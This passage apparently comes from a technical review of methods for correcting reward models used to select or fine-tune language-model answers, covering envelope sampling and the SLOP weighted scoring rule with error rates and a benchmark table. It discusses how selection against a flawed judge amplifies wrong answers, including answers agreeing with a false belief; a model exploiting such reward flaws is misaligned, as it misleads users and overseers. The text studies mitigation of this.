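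The model was wrong 3.1% of the time at first, and selection by the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers still left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 labels from envelope sampling brought it down to 2.1%. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 envelope samples, compared with more than 14,000 ordinary ones. These figures exaggerate the difference to expect in practice, because the correction for one answer didn't carry over to any other, whereas a real reward model might learn from a few examples that agreeing with a false belief is bad.

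In both experiments, labelling the copy's own outputs without the second step worked just as well. The clinical test could hardly have shown a difference, because the sampler kept 80% of the copy's notes, so no kind of note could become more than 1.25 times as common as in the copy's output. The evidence therefore mainly supports the simpler rule of labelling answers from a model already trained against the score.

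In rejection-sampled fine-tuning, the answers that pass the gate can stand in for the fine-tuned model's answers, since perfect training would make the model write exactly such answers. A developer can have people label a sample of them and correct the reward model before any fine-tuning. But the developer can't use these labels to find good answers that the gate wrongly rejects. Envelope sampling works better when the gate rejects good answers, or when the judge overrates several rare faults to different degrees.

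The method needs more expert labels when there are many harmless rare answers, because it can't distinguish them from harmful ones before the expert has labelled them. In simulations with four bad outputs that the judge overrated to different degrees, 16 labels removed over 90% of the regret when there were five possible outputs. With 17 possible outputs, this took up to 64 labels. There are vastly more possible essays, so for essays the method depends on corrections that apply to whole classes of answers. The corrected judge may also have other faults that only the next round of training exposes, and Dandapanthula and colleagues leave repeated correction to future work.

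### Tuning the selection rule with a few true rewards

A developer can also leave the reward models as they are and use labels to decide how much each one should count. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* does this with a "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", which gives SLOP its name. Several models score each candidate answer, and the score for selection is a weighted sum,

ω₁s₁ + ω₂s₂ + … + ω_m s_m − s₁,

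where s₁ is the log-probability of the answer under the model that wrote it. Subtracting s₁ once corrects for the fact that this model already writes likely answers more often. The gate then takes the highest-scoring candidate or picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores.

To set the weights, Wang and colleagues drew candidate answers to 200 questions, checked which answers were right, and adjusted the weights to maximise the average true reward. Their method extends the hedging method of Khalaf and colleagues, which tunes only the strength of selection. A weight can fall to zero, which removes a useless reward model, or become negative if high scores tend to go to wrong answers.

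The first test used multiple-choice science questions with images and an artificial reward model with adjustable accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model chose the right option 63.4% of the time when sampling and 66.1% when it always took its most likely option. With an accurate reward model, SLOP followed the reward model's scores. As the reward model got worse, SLOP's performance fell towards that of the language model alone. Below about 40% accuracy, roughly the level of random guessing on these questions, a negative weight made the score useful again. Following the same reward model without tuning would have given only that model's low accuracy.

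In the second test, four small language models scored answers to school mathematics problems by the probability they assigned to each one. The table shows accuracy averaged over candidate counts from 20 to 200.

| Model that wrote the answers | Single answer | Best version of best-of-n | SLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
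| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

SLOP gained 1 to 3 points over the strongest version of best-of-n for the three weaker models but nothing for Phi-3.5-mini. Much of the improvement over a single answer probably came from having a stronger model judge a weaker one. For Gemma's answers, the weight on Phi-3.5-mini's score was more than three times the next largest. Wang and colleagues also tried calculating the weights from the models' average scores and correlations, following their formula for correlated errors. With Gemma this gave 43.4%, no better than a single answer, apparently because the calculation was numerically unstable.

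SLOP protects against a generally unreliable reward model because it uses labels to detect the problem and lower that model's weight. It offers less protection against a reward model that is usually right but overrates one rare kind of answer. The same weights apply to every prompt, so lowering the model's weight enough to stop it from favoring those answers would also discard useful information about others. With only 200 questions, the overrated kind of answer may not even appear among the candidates.

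The weights are also fitted to one model's answers, and calibration can drift once fine-tuning changes that model, so a developer would have to refit them for each round. With 200 candidates for each of 200 questions, that means checking 40,000 answers per round. A program can check answers in mathematics, but people would have to judge essays, so a developer would have to use far fewer candidates per prompt.
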